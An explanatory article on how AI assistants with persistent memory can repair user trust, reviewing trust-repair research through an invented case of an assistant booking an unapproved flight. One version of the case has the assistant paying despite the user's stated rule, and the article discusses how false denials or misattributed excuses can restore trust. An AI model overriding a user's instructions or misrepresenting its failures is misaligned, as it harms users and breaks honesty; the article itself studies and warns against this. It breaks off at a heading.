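# How AI assistants with persistent memory should respond after breaking user trust

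## What counts as breaking trust, and what does the assistant remember?

An AI assistant with persistent memory is a program, built on a large language model, that stores information about its user outside the model and retrieves it in later conversations. Many of these assistants also send email, move appointments and pay for things on their users' behalf. Sooner or later, one of them does something its user had ruled out or botches a task the user had left to it. The user then has to decide whether to keep relying on it. Researchers use the term "trust repair" for whatever the assistant or its maker then says or does to raise trust again. How well a repair can work depends a good deal on the kind of failure and on what the assistant still has on record.

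In an invented case, a user tells her assistant in January to ask before it pays for anything, and the assistant agrees. In April she asks it to arrange her travel to a conference in Lisbon. The next morning she finds a confirmation in her inbox for a non-refundable 640-euro flight that she never approved.

The same confirmation could follow any of three failures. Perhaps the assistant asked about a flight and she said yes to "5/6", meaning 5 June, but the model read the date the American way and paid for 6 May. Or the rule to ask before paying was in the text the model was working from, and it mentioned the rule in its working notes, next to a remark that the fare would expire in ten minutes, but paid anyway. Or the conversation, open since January, had grown so long that software replaced its early part with a summary. The summary left out the rule, so the model no longer had the instruction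 to ask when it paid.

All three are breaches. A breach is an act or omission by the assistant that gives the user reason to trust it less. It need not cause harm. Even if the flight had suited her perfectly, she would have learned that the assistant sometimes pays for things she hasn't approved. The misread date is a competence breach, which the user blames on a lack of skill, knowledge or capacity. Paying despite the rule is an integrity breach, which she blames on disregard for a rule, a promise or the truth. Both definitions depend on her explanation of the failure, which may be wrong.

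The dropped rule is hard to classify. Losing an instruction looks like a lack of capacity, which would make it a competence breach. But the assistant had said it would ask, without any guarantee that the instruction would be kept until April. That looks more like a broken promise, although it is not obvious whose promise it was.

### Trust, and trust that the assistant deserves

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust between people in organisations as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another ...". The first party expects the other to do something important, and accepts the vulnerability whether or not it can monitor or control the other.

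By that last condition, someone who reads every email before the assistant sends it is using the assistant without trusting it to write email. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who distrusts a colleague but still cooperates, because a powerful manager would punish any foul play and she therefore has little at risk. Similarly, a user who keeps using the assistant after the flight may not have regained any trust. From here on, trust means a user's willingness to rely on the assistant without checking, for a given kind of task. The restriction to a kind of task also follows the 1995 paper, which describes a specialist whom colleagues trust with technical analysis but would not trust to make first contact with an important customer.

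Mayer and colleagues group the reasons one party earns more trust than another into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a specific domain. Benevolence is the extent to which the trusted party wants to do good to the person trusting them, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the person trusting finds acceptable, and one sign of it is that words and actions match. The misread date counts against the assistant's ability, and the payment that broke the rule counts against its integrity. Picking that airline because the assistant's maker earned a commission would have counted against its benevolence.

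Each of these is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. A junior employee might hesitate to tell a potential mentor about mistakes, even if she is very capable and has an excellent reputation, because she has no particular attachment to him. A well-meaning mentor who lacks ability can damage his career. Someone can also be predictable without being trusted. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, nobody brings her any. An assistant that always buys the cheapest fare without asking would likewise be predictable but not trusted.

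The scheme needs some adjustment to fit software. Mayer and colleagues wrote about perceived trustworthiness, which is what the trusting party believes. Here, trustworthiness means how far the assistant merits reliance, which a user can overestimate or underestimate. They also limited their definition to parties that seem to act with a will of their own, and a flight-booking program may have no goodwill to perceive. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) adapts the three factors to machines, based on what people can find out about one. Performance is what the machine does, and corresponds to ability. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation, and corresponds to integrity. Purpose is why the designers built it, and corresponds to benevolence, so on this reading the goodwill is the company's.

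Lee and See focused mainly on whether trust matches what the machine can do, which they call calibration. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities. In one of their examples, the automated navigation on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Trust can also be too low, as it was among paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. A repair that raises trust is therefore an improvement only if trust was too low.

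Trust is calibrated when it matches the assistant's trustworthiness, and warranted when it also rests on evidence of that trustworthiness. If a user relies on an assistant because it apologised charmingly, and the assistant happens to deserve that trust, the user's trust is calibrated only by luck. A similar apology from a less trustworthy assistant could mislead them.

Lee and See add that trust can be more or less specific. A person whose trust has high functional specificity trusts each function according to what it can do, rather than trusting or distrusting the system as a whole. The user in the example could sensibly stop trusting the assistant with payments and still trust it to find restaurants. Trust can also be specific in time, changing as the machine's capabilities change from moment to moment. That would have been hard for the user, because the assistant became less safe to leave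 alone with a credit card after the summary dropped the rule, and she may have had no sign that anything had changed.

### How an assistant remembers

A language model on its own carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. It keeps a short-term cache during a conversation, which the system then discards. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model has no access to what the user said last week unless something supplies it again. Persistent memory is the system that supplies it. As of late 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta's assistants all have some form of persistent memory, and Anthropic turns Claude's on by default for individual users, including those with free accounts.

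Information has to be saved before an assistant can remember it. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's original memory of April 2024 took notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an explicit request to remember. A year later the company added a background process that builds a picture of the user from many chats, and in June 2026 it began to release a rebuilt version. Claude writes notes by topic during the conversation. Meta AI saves a detail when the user asks or when the software recognises one as relevant, and then displays a "Memory updated" notice. In all of these systems, the software selects much of what is saved, so an instruction mentioned once in passing, such as "Ask me before you pay", may not be saved.

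Assistants keep these notes in several places. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (standing directions entered in the settings), files, and connected apps such as Gmail. Claude keeps a short file for each topic. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that each project has its own memory, separate from other projects and from ordinary chats. Cowork, the feature for handing Claude whole tasks, shares the chat memory when it runs in the cloud but uses no memory when it runs on the user's own computer. A payment rule that a user gave in chat would therefore carry over only to Cowork tasks run in the cloud.

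A stored memory can affect an answer only if the assistant retrieves it. ChatGPT looks for stored context only when that seems likely to improve the response. Claude searches old chats by retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds passages relevant to the current request and adds them to the text the model reads. A request to sort out travel to Lisbon might well bring back her seat preference and her passport name, but it would bring back a sentence about payments only if the search treated that sentence as relevant to travel. Uddin and colleagues found that retrieval also often brings back outdated notes.

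A long conversation can also exceed the context window, which is the amount of text a model can read at once. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Context compaction replaces a long conversation with a shorter summary so that the model can go on working. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version for developers in which Claude writes the summary, either when the developer's program requests one or when the conversation reaches a set number of tokens. The developer can keep the most recent turns word for word, but an instruction from January is older than those and remains only if the summary includes it.

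In one published default prompt for this job, Anthropic asks the model to write down "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings". The model must then judge whether a standing instruction about payments is helpful to a task about conference travel. Anthropic advises developers to write their own prompt when the default summary drops something that a later turn needs, but a developer may learn of the omission only after that turn has gone wrong. The omission would be even harder to find with OpenAI's equivalent, because the compacted item is encrypted and the company describes it as opaque and not meant for people to interpret.

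How much the user can check for herself depends on the assistant. Everything in Claude's saved memory appears under Topics in the settings, where she can read, edit or delete it. If the payment rule is missing there, Claude did not save it, though a search of old chats may still turn it up. ChatGPT shows a memory summary, but OpenAI says it may omit details, so a rule's absence there is only weak evidence that it wasn't saved. Some ChatGPT answers also list sources, but the list may not show every factor. Gemini usually labels answers that draw on saved information, but Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* warns that the label is occasionally wrong.

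Deleting information from an assistant's memory is more complicated than it looks. Deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, and deleting the memory leaves the conversation in place. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to the matter less but does not erase the original. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Claude's notes also remain after the chat that produced them is deleted. Google tells users who want Gemini to forget something from a connected app to delete the chats and disconnect the app, since doing only one leaves a copy that Gemini can still access.

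A user who wants to find out why a payment went through needs a record of what the assistant did, such as the audit trail that Meta promises for its new personal agent in *Introducing Muse* (2026). A memory of her preferences, such as a note that she prefers morning flights, doesn't include that record.

### The model, the product and the provider

The user says that "the assistant" booked the flight, but the assistant she trusts could be any of three things. The model is the trained network that reads text and produces the next step. The product is the software around it, including the memory, the compaction and the permissions. The provider is the company that builds or runs the whole system.

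Muse, which Meta launched in September 2026, is an unusually clear example of the division. The model Muse Spark powers the agent, and a separate system, Sentinel, stands between the agent and the internet. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse can suggest an action, and Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. Meta says that Muse checks with the user before making a purchase.

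If the Lisbon flight booking went through a gate like that, the user in the second and third versions would be asked to approve a payment, and no money would move until she answered. In the first version she would also get a request, for a flight on 6 May, but she might not notice the date. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start approving by reflex, so Muse lets lower-risk tasks through once the user has authorised them.

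The gate is a real repair, but it changes the product and not the model. If the model could read the user's rule and paid anyway, it still has whatever tendency led it to do so, and she has probably given it other rules that no gate enforces. For example, she may have told it not to mention her job search when it writes to colleagues, and a permission to send email does not restrict what the email says. In the terms of Mayer and colleagues, a control has replaced trust for payments, and she has no new grounds for trusting the model with anything else.

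A repair to the model can fail in the same way. Suppose the provider trains the next model to give far more weight to users' instructions. That would help in the second version of the story but do very little in the third, because the model cannot give weight to an instruction that is missing from the summary.

Trust in the provider depends on different things. Lee and See cite research in which employees' trust in a supervisor depended on the supervisor's perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organisation depended on how supportive and just they found it. A user of Muse might reasonably care that Meta can use the queries she sends to its models unless she switches that off, or that the company is exploring ways to earn money from commerce inside the product. She can't judge either from how the agent handled the flight. A refund from the provider would show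 that it treats customers decently when things go wrong, but it wouldn't change the model or the memory.

Providers can also lose a rule themselves. In 2026 Anthropic moved users from an older memory system to a new one, and told anyone who thought Claude had forgotten something in the move to export the old memory by 9 September and paste the missing part back in. If the payment rule had vanished that way, the model would not have been at fault, and changing the model would not prevent it from happening again.

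This also more or less settles whose promise was broken when the rule was dropped. The model wrote "I'll ask first", but only the product could keep the instruction available to the model until April, and the provider decided how reliably the product would do that. If the assistant now apologises and says it will be more careful next time, it is promising more care from the model, although the fault was in the memory.

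## What repairs trust between people?

Researchers usually study trust repair by staging a breach and varying what the person at fault says next. Much of the later work builds on an experiment in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004), in which 200 business students played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a videotaped job interview in which the recruiter confronted the candidate with an accusation from her references. They had said that she filed a tax return at her last firm that understated a client's capital gains.

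In one version, the references say the candidate didn't know the tax code well enough, a competence breach. In the other, they say she did it on purpose, an integrity breach. The recruiter has only this hearsay to go on. The candidate then either apologises, taking responsibility and saying it won't happen again, or denies the accusation, blaming office politics at her old firm and saying the new one would have nothing to worry about.

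Hearsay alone lowered ratings of the candidate. In a pilot study, 71 other students rated her just before and just after the accusation, without hearing her reply. On a seven-point scale, her integrity rating fell from 5.11 to 2.14 when she was accused of deliberate misfiling, and her competence rating fell from 5.64 to 2.68 when she was accused of ignorance.

Whether the candidate did better by denying the accusation or apologising depended on what she was accused of. When the references said she had done it on purpose, students who heard her deny it rated her integrity higher than those who heard her apologise (4.39 against 2.73) and were more willing to hire her (4.45 against 3.57). When the references blamed ignorance, the apology led to higher ratings for integrity (5.32 against 4.27) and, by a smaller margin, for willingness to hire (4.56 against 4.22). Neither reply generally restored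 the ratings to the level the pilot group had given before the accusation.

### When the evidence comes in

The students in that experiment never learned whether the candidate was guilty. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues had 444 students read a ruling from the state accountancy board after the interview. The board found the candidate either guilty or innocent. The average ratings were as follows.

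| Charge and ruling | Integrity after apology | Integrity after denial | Hiring after apology | Hiring after denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence, guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Integrity, guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 | 4.07 | 2.82 |
| Competence, innocent | 5.34 | 5.07 | 5.20 | 5.31 |
| Integrity, innocent | 3.39 | 5.30 | 4.38 | 5.67 |

Taking both charges together, the apology now did better if the board found her guilty, and the denial did better if it found her innocent. So denying deliberate misfiling, which had been her best reply while the facts were unclear, hurt her job prospects once the board contradicted it.

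Students who knew that a woman had deliberately misfiled a tax return and then lied about it thought her about as honest as students who knew she had admitted doing it deliberately. Perhaps both groups already thought so little of her integrity that a lie could hardly lower their opinion further. Kim and colleagues call this pattern irrational because people who lie about an integrity breach face little more penalty than people who admit one. They suggest that managers create stronger incentives for honesty.

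An AI assistant that has done something wrong is usually in a position more like the candidate's after the ruling than before it. The user in the Lisbon example had the airline's confirmation in her inbox before the assistant said anything, so if the assistant denied making the payment, she could disprove that in seconds. Such a record shows what happened but often not why, and the interview experiments suggest that her trust will depend heavily on which explanation she believes.

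In the rows for an innocent candidate, one who apologised for deliberate misfiling scored 3.39 for integrity, while one who denied it scored 5.30. An assistant could also lose trust by apologising for something it hadn't done. Suppose the user had approved the flight late one evening and forgotten. An assistant that apologises whenever a user complains would confess to breaking her rule, and she could then see from the log that it hadn't. She would have reason to doubt its other apologies.

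### How people judge skill and character

Kim and colleagues used a 1979 model by the psychologists Reeder and Brewer to explain why the two charges call for different replies. People assume that a skilled person can perform well or badly, depending on effort and circumstances, while an unskilled person can only perform badly. One success is therefore strong evidence of skill, and one failure is weak evidence against it. People also assume that a dishonest person will often behave honestly, because someone is watching or because cheating wouldn't pay, but that an honest person won't cheat at all. One honest act is therefore weak evidence of honesty, while people take one dishonest act to reveal the person's character. In the paper's examples, people consider someone a home-run hitter after a single home run, despite later strikeouts, and an embezzler after a single theft, despite years without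 another.

Someone who apologizes admits the breach and signals an intention to do better. After a breach of competence, the admission does little damage because capable people make mistakes, and the intention to improve is believable. After a breach of integrity, the admission is close to decisive evidence of dishonesty, and the stated intention helps little because a dishonest person would profess it too. Someone who denies the breach avoids the admission but can't promise to improve, so denial works better than apology only when the admission would do more harm than the promise would do good.

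The second experiment gives this account some support. The difference between the two charges persisted after the board had ruled, which it shouldn't have if apologies and denials worked only as evidence of whether the candidate was guilty. One result from the first experiment fits the account less well. An apology for ignorance of the tax code should work by persuading people that the candidate will be competent in future, but her perceived competence was almost the same after an apology as after a denial (4.56 against 4.46). The apology did raise her perceived integrity, which statistically accounted for the effect on hiring, so admitting a mistake may work mainly because it looks honest.

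The candidate filed the same tax return in every version. When she gave the same apology, students rated her integrity at 5.32 if they thought the error came from ignorance and 2.73 if they thought it was deliberate. In *Removing the shadow of suspicion*, a Washington University in St. Louis news release on the study, researcher Kurt Dirks said that many breaches are ambiguous enough to describe in several ways. He added that the description can matter as much as the evidence or the reply. An assistant that had read the payment rule and paid anyway could say "I'm sorry, I lost track of your instruction". That would present an integrity breach as a competence breach, and users would probably respond to it better than to the truth.

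### Excuses and silence

A person can also admit the act but point to outside causes. In *When More Blame is Better than Less*, Kim, Dirks and colleagues (2006) showed 189 college students an accountant who had misfiled a return and apologised. She either took the blame herself (an internal attribution) or pointed to outside causes (an external attribution). Taking the blame repaired more trust after a competence breach, while pointing to outside causes repaired more after an integrity breach.

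Excuses helped after integrity breaches, which is when people have most reason to doubt them. The researchers concluded that being guilty of such a breach does so much damage that even an excuse people are likely to question can be worth making. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Asking forgiveness is not always as easy as saying ‘I’m sorry’*, Dirks explained that people assume someone who has acted immorally once will probably do it again. When such a person accepts full blame, he said, "people's brains have a hard time believing it".

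An assistant's mistake will sometimes have an external cause. If software dropped the payment rule from a summary, the assistant can accurately say that "the instruction was no longer in the text I was working from." But an assistant trained to give whatever excuse restores the most trust would say the same thing, so the user can't learn much from the explanation.

Declining to answer an accusation turned out to be a poor option. In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) showed 102 graduate students the accountant's interview with a third possible reply, in which she declines to say whether the accusation is true because the details are confidential. After the integrity charge, students rated her integrity at 3.57, higher than when she apologized (2.22) but lower than when she denied the charge (4.41). After the competence charge, they rated it at 4.17, about the same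 as for a denial and well below the 4.98 for an apology.

A follow-up with 241 undergraduates in Singapore used a case closer to the forgotten payment rule. The head of a struggling company asks his staff to take a pay cut of about 10 per cent and promises to give up a stock payout of similar proportion. The staff agree. A month later, insiders say that he received the stock after all, because his contract prevented the company from taking it back. In one version he knew this when he made the promise, and in the other he didn't.

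The man who didn't know made a promise he couldn't keep, much like the assistant that lost the payment rule. Students rated his integrity highest if he apologised (4.70), lower if he denied receiving the stock (3.99) and lowest if he refused to comment (3.60). The man who knew got low ratings whatever his response, but a denial did better than an apology (2.81 against 2.27). Refusing to comment did nearly as well as a denial, and students were equally willing to put themselves at risk with him after either one.

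Ferrin and colleagues attribute the weakness of silence to how people process accusations. They cite experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert suggesting that people believe a statement as they understand it, and reject it afterwards only if they have the time and motivation. On this account, the listener already believes the charge by the time the accused person declines to comment, and silence gives them no reason to stop believing it. Silence was weak even though the students in Singapore thought the refusal fairly legitimate, with a median rating of 4.33 out of 7. An assistant that answers a complaint about a payment with "I'm unable to discuss that" might get a similar reaction, even if there is a good policy behind the refusal.

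Companies that deny wrongdoing seem to benefit much as individuals do. Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017), in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, gave 282 students at Lund University invented newspaper articles about a Swedish energy company suspected of bribing foreign officials. Some read that investigations were still under way. Others read that hidden-camera footage showed an official taking a bribe from one of the company's executives. The researchers expected an apology to work better than a denial among students who read about the footage, but denial still repaired trust more.

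Even with the footage, the company's perceived integrity was higher after a denial (3.16) than after an apology (2.43), and willingness to trust the company was about the same after either reply. The students rated the strength of that evidence at only 4.84 out of 7, so the footage left room for doubt that the accountancy board's ruling did not. Fuoli and colleagues also wonder whether students in a country with little corruption found it hard to believe that a Swedish company had paid bribes.

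Denial does not always have the advantage, either. In *Communication after an integrity based trust violation*, an experiment with 368 people on how organisations respond after an ethical failure, participants found an apology more credible than an excuse or a refusal. That credibility helped to restore trust, but the apology also had an effect that reduced it.

### What good conduct does

In all of these studies, people judge a stranger once, from a video or an article, and have no further dealings with them. A user who has been let down by an assistant can watch what it does next. *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) comes closer to the user's situation, with a game played for money over seven rounds.

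In each round, the participant receives 6 dollars and can keep them or pass them to a partner. If the participant passes the money, it triples to 18 dollars, and the partner decides how much to send back. Passing measures trust because it pays only if the partner returns more than 6 dollars. The partner was fictitious, and the researchers scripted its moves so that all 262 participants saw it return nothing in the first two rounds and 9 dollars in every later one.

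Only the messages varied between participants. Before each of the first two rounds, half the participants received a handwritten note in which their partner said he or she would return 12 dollars. The researchers call this deception. Before the third round, participants received a promise to return 9 dollars every time, an apology ("I really screwed up"), both or neither.

Good conduct alone was enough to restore trust among participants who had not been deceived. Based on a statistical model fitted to the results, their projected long-run rate of passing is about 89 per cent, even without any message. The rate is about 52 per cent for participants who had been deceived and received no later message. Both groups had lost the same amount whenever they passed, and both then saw the same run of fair returns. The projections extend beyond the end of the game, but the gap was already about as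 wide by the sixth round.

The promise made recovery faster. When there had been no earlier deception, it raised the rate of passing in the third round by 58 percentage points, but in the long run the partner's conduct restored trust just as well without it. After deception, the promise had almost no immediate effect. The apology made no significant difference to passing at any stage.

That last result seems to contradict the interview experiments, but the apologies were different. The accountant promised that it wouldn't happen again, while the partner in the game expressed regret without offering a promise, explanation or compensation. Schweitzer and colleagues point out this difference, which raises the possibility that much of the apology's effect in the interviews came from the promise. They also note that their participants had lost a chance at real money, whereas people in most earlier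 studies judged a hypothetical offence.

The finding about deception should concern designers of assistants that make commitments. Schweitzer and colleagues define deception as intentional, but participants couldn't observe intent, only a written assurance and then an action that contradicted it. The user in the Lisbon example saw the same thing, so she may react as if she had been lied to even if the only fault was in a summary. This suggests that an assistant should be slow to give assurances its memory can't back up, because breaking one could do more lasting harm than the payment.

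The researchers acknowledge that conditions in the game also favoured recovery. Even in rounds when participants kept their money, they found out what the partner would have returned. Outside the laboratory, someone who stops relying on another person often stops seeing how that person behaves. If the user responds to the flight by taking away the assistant's access to payments, the assistant can't show her that it would now ask first. The partners were also anonymous and had no history together. Schweitzer and colleagues cite earlier theory that a breach does more harm in an established relationship. Months of use and stored notes may come to resemble such a relationship.

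### Regained trust is the wrong yardstick

These experiments score a reply by how much trust it restores, regardless of whether the person replying deserves that trust. A false denial therefore counts as a successful repair if people believe it.

*Denial and Empathy* (2019) asked 240 students to imagine that they were accountants at a start-up whose boss commits an integrity breach, which costs them a promotion or costs the whole department its bonuses. When confronted, the boss apologises or denies the breach, with or without showing empathy for the employee's anger. Denial combined with empathy markedly raised the students' view of the boss's integrity, even though the scenario describes the boss as having committed the breach. The paper presents this as help for leaders who need to restore trust, but it could equally serve as a warning that showing empathy makes a lie more effective.

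Fuoli and colleagues warn that guilty companies could use denial to escape responsibility. They write that nobody should read their results as guidelines and that companies should never lie to the people who depend on them. They measured only immediate reactions, so their experiment doesn't show what happens to a company whose denial is later proven false. These results don't justify a false or evasive denial by an assistant, though whether such a denial amounts to manipulation is a separate question.

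The money game allows a better test, because trust in each round can be compared with what the partner was about to do. In the first two rounds the partner was going to return nothing, so participants did best to keep their 6 dollars. From the third round on, passing them on was worth 9 dollars. The false assurances raised passing in the second round by 35 percentage points, even though the partner had already broken one. The promise before the third round raised passing by more than that. Both messages increased trust, but only the promise moved participants towards the choice that earned them more.

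Participants could not tell the two apart when they read them. Both were handwritten notes, and the partner gave up nothing by sending them. The partner kept the promise only because the researchers had scripted it, and the note would presumably have been just as persuasive in the third round if they had scripted the partner to break it.

A provider could easily repeat the mistake with an assistant. It could test many replies to users who complain about an unapproved payment, and keep the one after which most of them leave payments switched on. Like these experiments, that test would measure whether users' trust returns. To find out whether users were right to leave payments on, the provider would also have to count how often the assistant later paid without asking.

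## Do people respond the same way to machines?

The replies in those experiments came from people or companies. Users know that an AI assistant is software, so the same words may affect them differently. Researchers who study trust in machines have started from two opposing expectations.

On the "computers are social actors" view, people apply the rules of human conversation to computers without noticing. If so, an apology from a machine should work much like one from a person. On the rival view, people expect machines to be nearly perfect and other people to make mistakes, so a machine's error disappoints them more than a person's. A related idea is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice even when it is better than a person's. This reluctance grows after people see the machine fail.

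### Early experiments with robots and automation

One early experiment tested a broken promise similar to the broken payment rule. Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, in *I Don't Believe You* (2019), had 82 people play ten one-minute rounds of a shooting game against a small humanoid robot called Echo. Before the third round, Echo promised not to use a power-up that freezes the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds, but then used it anyway.

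Echo either said it had hit the wrong button, which made the act look like a competence breach, or cried "Yes! You're immobilized!", which made it look like an integrity breach. After the round, it either apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied having pushed the button. In the next round, participants got a power-up that let them freeze Echo. Doing so earned fewer points than the alternative, so it was mainly a way to frustrate the robot.

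When Echo had blamed the wrong button, 14 per cent of participants froze it after an apology and 29 per cent after a denial. When it had celebrated, the figures were 30 and 60 per cent respectively. The difference between the two kinds of breach had disappeared by the later power-ups.

A questionnaire at the end gave slightly different results. After the competence breach, people who heard an apology reported more trust than those who heard a denial (3.54 against 2.73 on a seven-point scale), as Kim and colleagues had found with the accountant. After the integrity breach, trust did not differ significantly between the two groups. Denial had helped the accountant after an integrity breach, but it did not clearly help Echo, and it provoked the most retaliation. Participants had just watched the robot celebrate, so they had little reason to believe that it hadn't pushed the button.

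Some participants treated Echo as a social partner. Twenty reported that they had promised in return not to freeze it, and 90 per cent of those never froze it, even though Echo had broken its own promise. Only 52 per cent of the other participants never froze it. Sebo and colleagues suggest that people who readily make promises to a robot may simply be more trusting in general.

*Exploring the Efficacy of Social Trust Repair in Human-Automation Interactions* (Quinn, 2018) tested software without a body. Participants played taxi drivers who chose fares with the help of an automated adviser called TED, which failed on 40 of the 200 trials in each of two blocks. In one block, TED's messages attributed the failures to inability, such as a miscalculated route. In the other, the messages attributed them to priorities that conflicted with the driver's, such as helping the company's reputation by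 sending a better-rated taxi. Some participants always received apologies, and others always received denials of fault.

Quinn analysed the answers of 65 people. Those who received apologies trusted TED more after failures of ability (69.7 out of 100) than after failures caused by its priorities (61.6). Among those who received denials, trust did not differ significantly between the two kinds of failure (66.8 and 71.2, respectively). This reproduces the human pattern for apologies but not for denials.

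Since every participant received one reply or the other, the experiment can't show whether either was better than no reply. Participants also may not have seen the "integrity" failures as failures of integrity. Quinn asked only the first 20 participants to rate TED's integrity, and their ratings were almost the same after both kinds of failure. Drivers may have thought that TED was following company policy and that the company was to blame.

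In *Lying About Lying* (2023), Rogers, Webber and Howard tested how well different apologies repair trust after a robot lies. Participants in a driving simulation were rushing a friend to hospital when a robotic assistant falsely warned them of police ahead. A bare "I'm sorry" that didn't mention the lie repaired more trust than apologies that admitted it. Among the apologies that admitted the lie, one that explained the reason for it worked best. None of the apologies fully restored trust. The bare apology presumably did well because some people took the false warning for a malfunction, and the apology didn't correct that belief.

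In *Having the Right Attitude* (2022), Esterwood and Robert counted three studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust, three in which it didn't, and one in which it made matters worse. Explanations had worked in one study and failed in three. In one experiment, a promise helped only if the robot also explained the failure. Esterwood and Robert suspected that people's attitudes partly explained these mixed results. In their own experiment, 100 people checked boxes that a robot fetched in a virtual warehouse. How well a repair worked depended on how much the person liked the idea of working with robots, especially when the robot made a promise.

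Some of the conflict probably arises because researchers use "apology" for quite different messages. In its apology, Echo accepted the blame and promised not to repeat the act. The warehouse robot said only "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time". In Schweitzer and colleagues' money game, an apology without a promise had no significant effect even between people. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a paper on robots that fail repeatedly, lists an apology combined with an explanation among the most effective repairs so far.

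### When the machine explains a choice

An explanation can help or hurt depending on what it reveals. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (2025), sent 44 students, most of them Dutch, on two virtual military scouting missions. A partner led the way and warned of explosives. Half the students had a four-legged robot as their partner, and the others had a human soldier. Partway through each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead, startling the student but causing no harm.

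Soon afterwards the partner explained itself. In one mission it described an error, saying "I failed to advise you correctly" because "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the other it described a choice, saying that it had advised the quickest route because they were losing time, and that it knew this had exposed the student to danger. Students rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5 at three points in each mission. The averages below combine ratings of the robot and the human.

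| Quality and explanation | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, error | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability, choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence, error | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence, choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity, error | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity, choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After the partner admitted an error, ratings of its ability, benevolence and integrity all rose, and the last two returned almost to where they had started. After it described a choice, only the ability rating recovered, and only partly. The integrity rating barely changed, and the benevolence rating fell even lower than it had after the explosion.

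Kox and colleagues had expected that if the robot admitted its sensors were weak, this would do little to make it seem more capable, but it helped. They offer two possible reasons. The robot took responsibility, which made the explanation something like an apology. Some students also distinguished the robot from its equipment, and one wrote that it "bases its decisions on what its sensors detect". The message may therefore have worked partly by shifting the blame to the sensors, even though it began with "I failed".

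The experiment had no version in which the partner said nothing, so part of each recovery may have come from walking on without another explosion. That doesn't account for the difference in recovery between the two explanations, because the same amount of walking followed both.

The robot and the human fared the same. In earlier experiments, people seemed to judge other people by their intentions and machines by their results, but here the reason for the failure mattered just as much when the partner was a robot. With only 22 students per partner, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Both partners were virtual characters who gave instructions that sounded recorded and couldn't hear a reply, which may have made the human partner, a soldier, seem less human than a real one.

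The assistant in the second version of the Lisbon story would be giving the choice explanation if it said that it had paid because the fare was about to expire. Based on these results, the user would probably think it cared less about her interests than she had thought before the explanation. She would have good reason to, because the assistant did put the fare ahead of her rule, and she now knows something about how it sets priorities. Kox and colleagues similarly argue that such information can help people adjust their trust to what a partner is really like. By that standard, an explanation may be useful even if it lowers trust.

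However, the students' behaviour might not have changed much. They liked the partner that described a choice less than the one that described an error, but their willingness to take each one on another mission did not differ significantly.

### Apologies and explanations from chatbots

Most of these robots and advisers used a short list of prepared lines. Chatbots built on language models can say almost anything, so their designers must choose among many possible apologies. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) asked 162 online workers to compare three kinds: rote (a stock phrase), explanatory (an account of what went wrong) and empathic (an acknowledgement of how the mistake affected the user). The workers read exchanges in which a chatbot gave a biased answer, made something up or got a fact wrong, then apologised and corrected itself.

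The workers generally preferred the explanatory apology, but they favoured the empathic one after a biased answer and had no clear preference after a fabrication. This makes sense if people want an apology to address whatever bothered them. The user with the Lisbon flight has lost 640 euros and wants to know whether it will happen again, so a paragraph about her feelings could irritate her. But the workers were choosing between apologies on a screen, for mistakes that had not harmed them, and people may prefer an apology that does little to change what they do.

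An online experiment with 261 people, described by TU Dortmund, measured behaviour as well as self-reported trust. After a simulated failure, a conversational agent either responded in a human-like way or gave an explanation using methods from explainable AI, which aim to show how a system arrives at its output. Both approaches restored about the same level of trust according to participants' ratings, but significantly more people kept using the agent after the explanation. A provider relying on a satisfaction survey would have seen no difference between the two.

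Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a physical task in which participants built LEGO cars with instructions from a chat assistant that made mistakes. Trust was significantly higher when the assistant acknowledged its mistakes than when it made no attempt at repair, and repair tended to work better when it came early. Klein and colleagues conclude that communicating failures matters for calibrated trust. But if an assistant gives wrong instructions as often after its apology as before, a builder who trusts it more will follow more of them.

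The best time for a repair may also depend on when the user next has a decision to make. Quinn cites an experiment by Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) with a simulated robot guide that had already misled people. Its apologies and promises affected whether people followed it only if it made them immediately before that choice. This doesn't have to conflict with the LEGO result, because someone building a car makes another decision every few seconds. The user in the Lisbon example might not ask the assistant to buy anything for weeks. A prompt apology would tell her what had happened, but a reminder at the next purchase might have more influence on whether she lets the assistant pay. The assistant could give that reminder only if it still had a record of the failure.

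### Corrections from the chatbot itself

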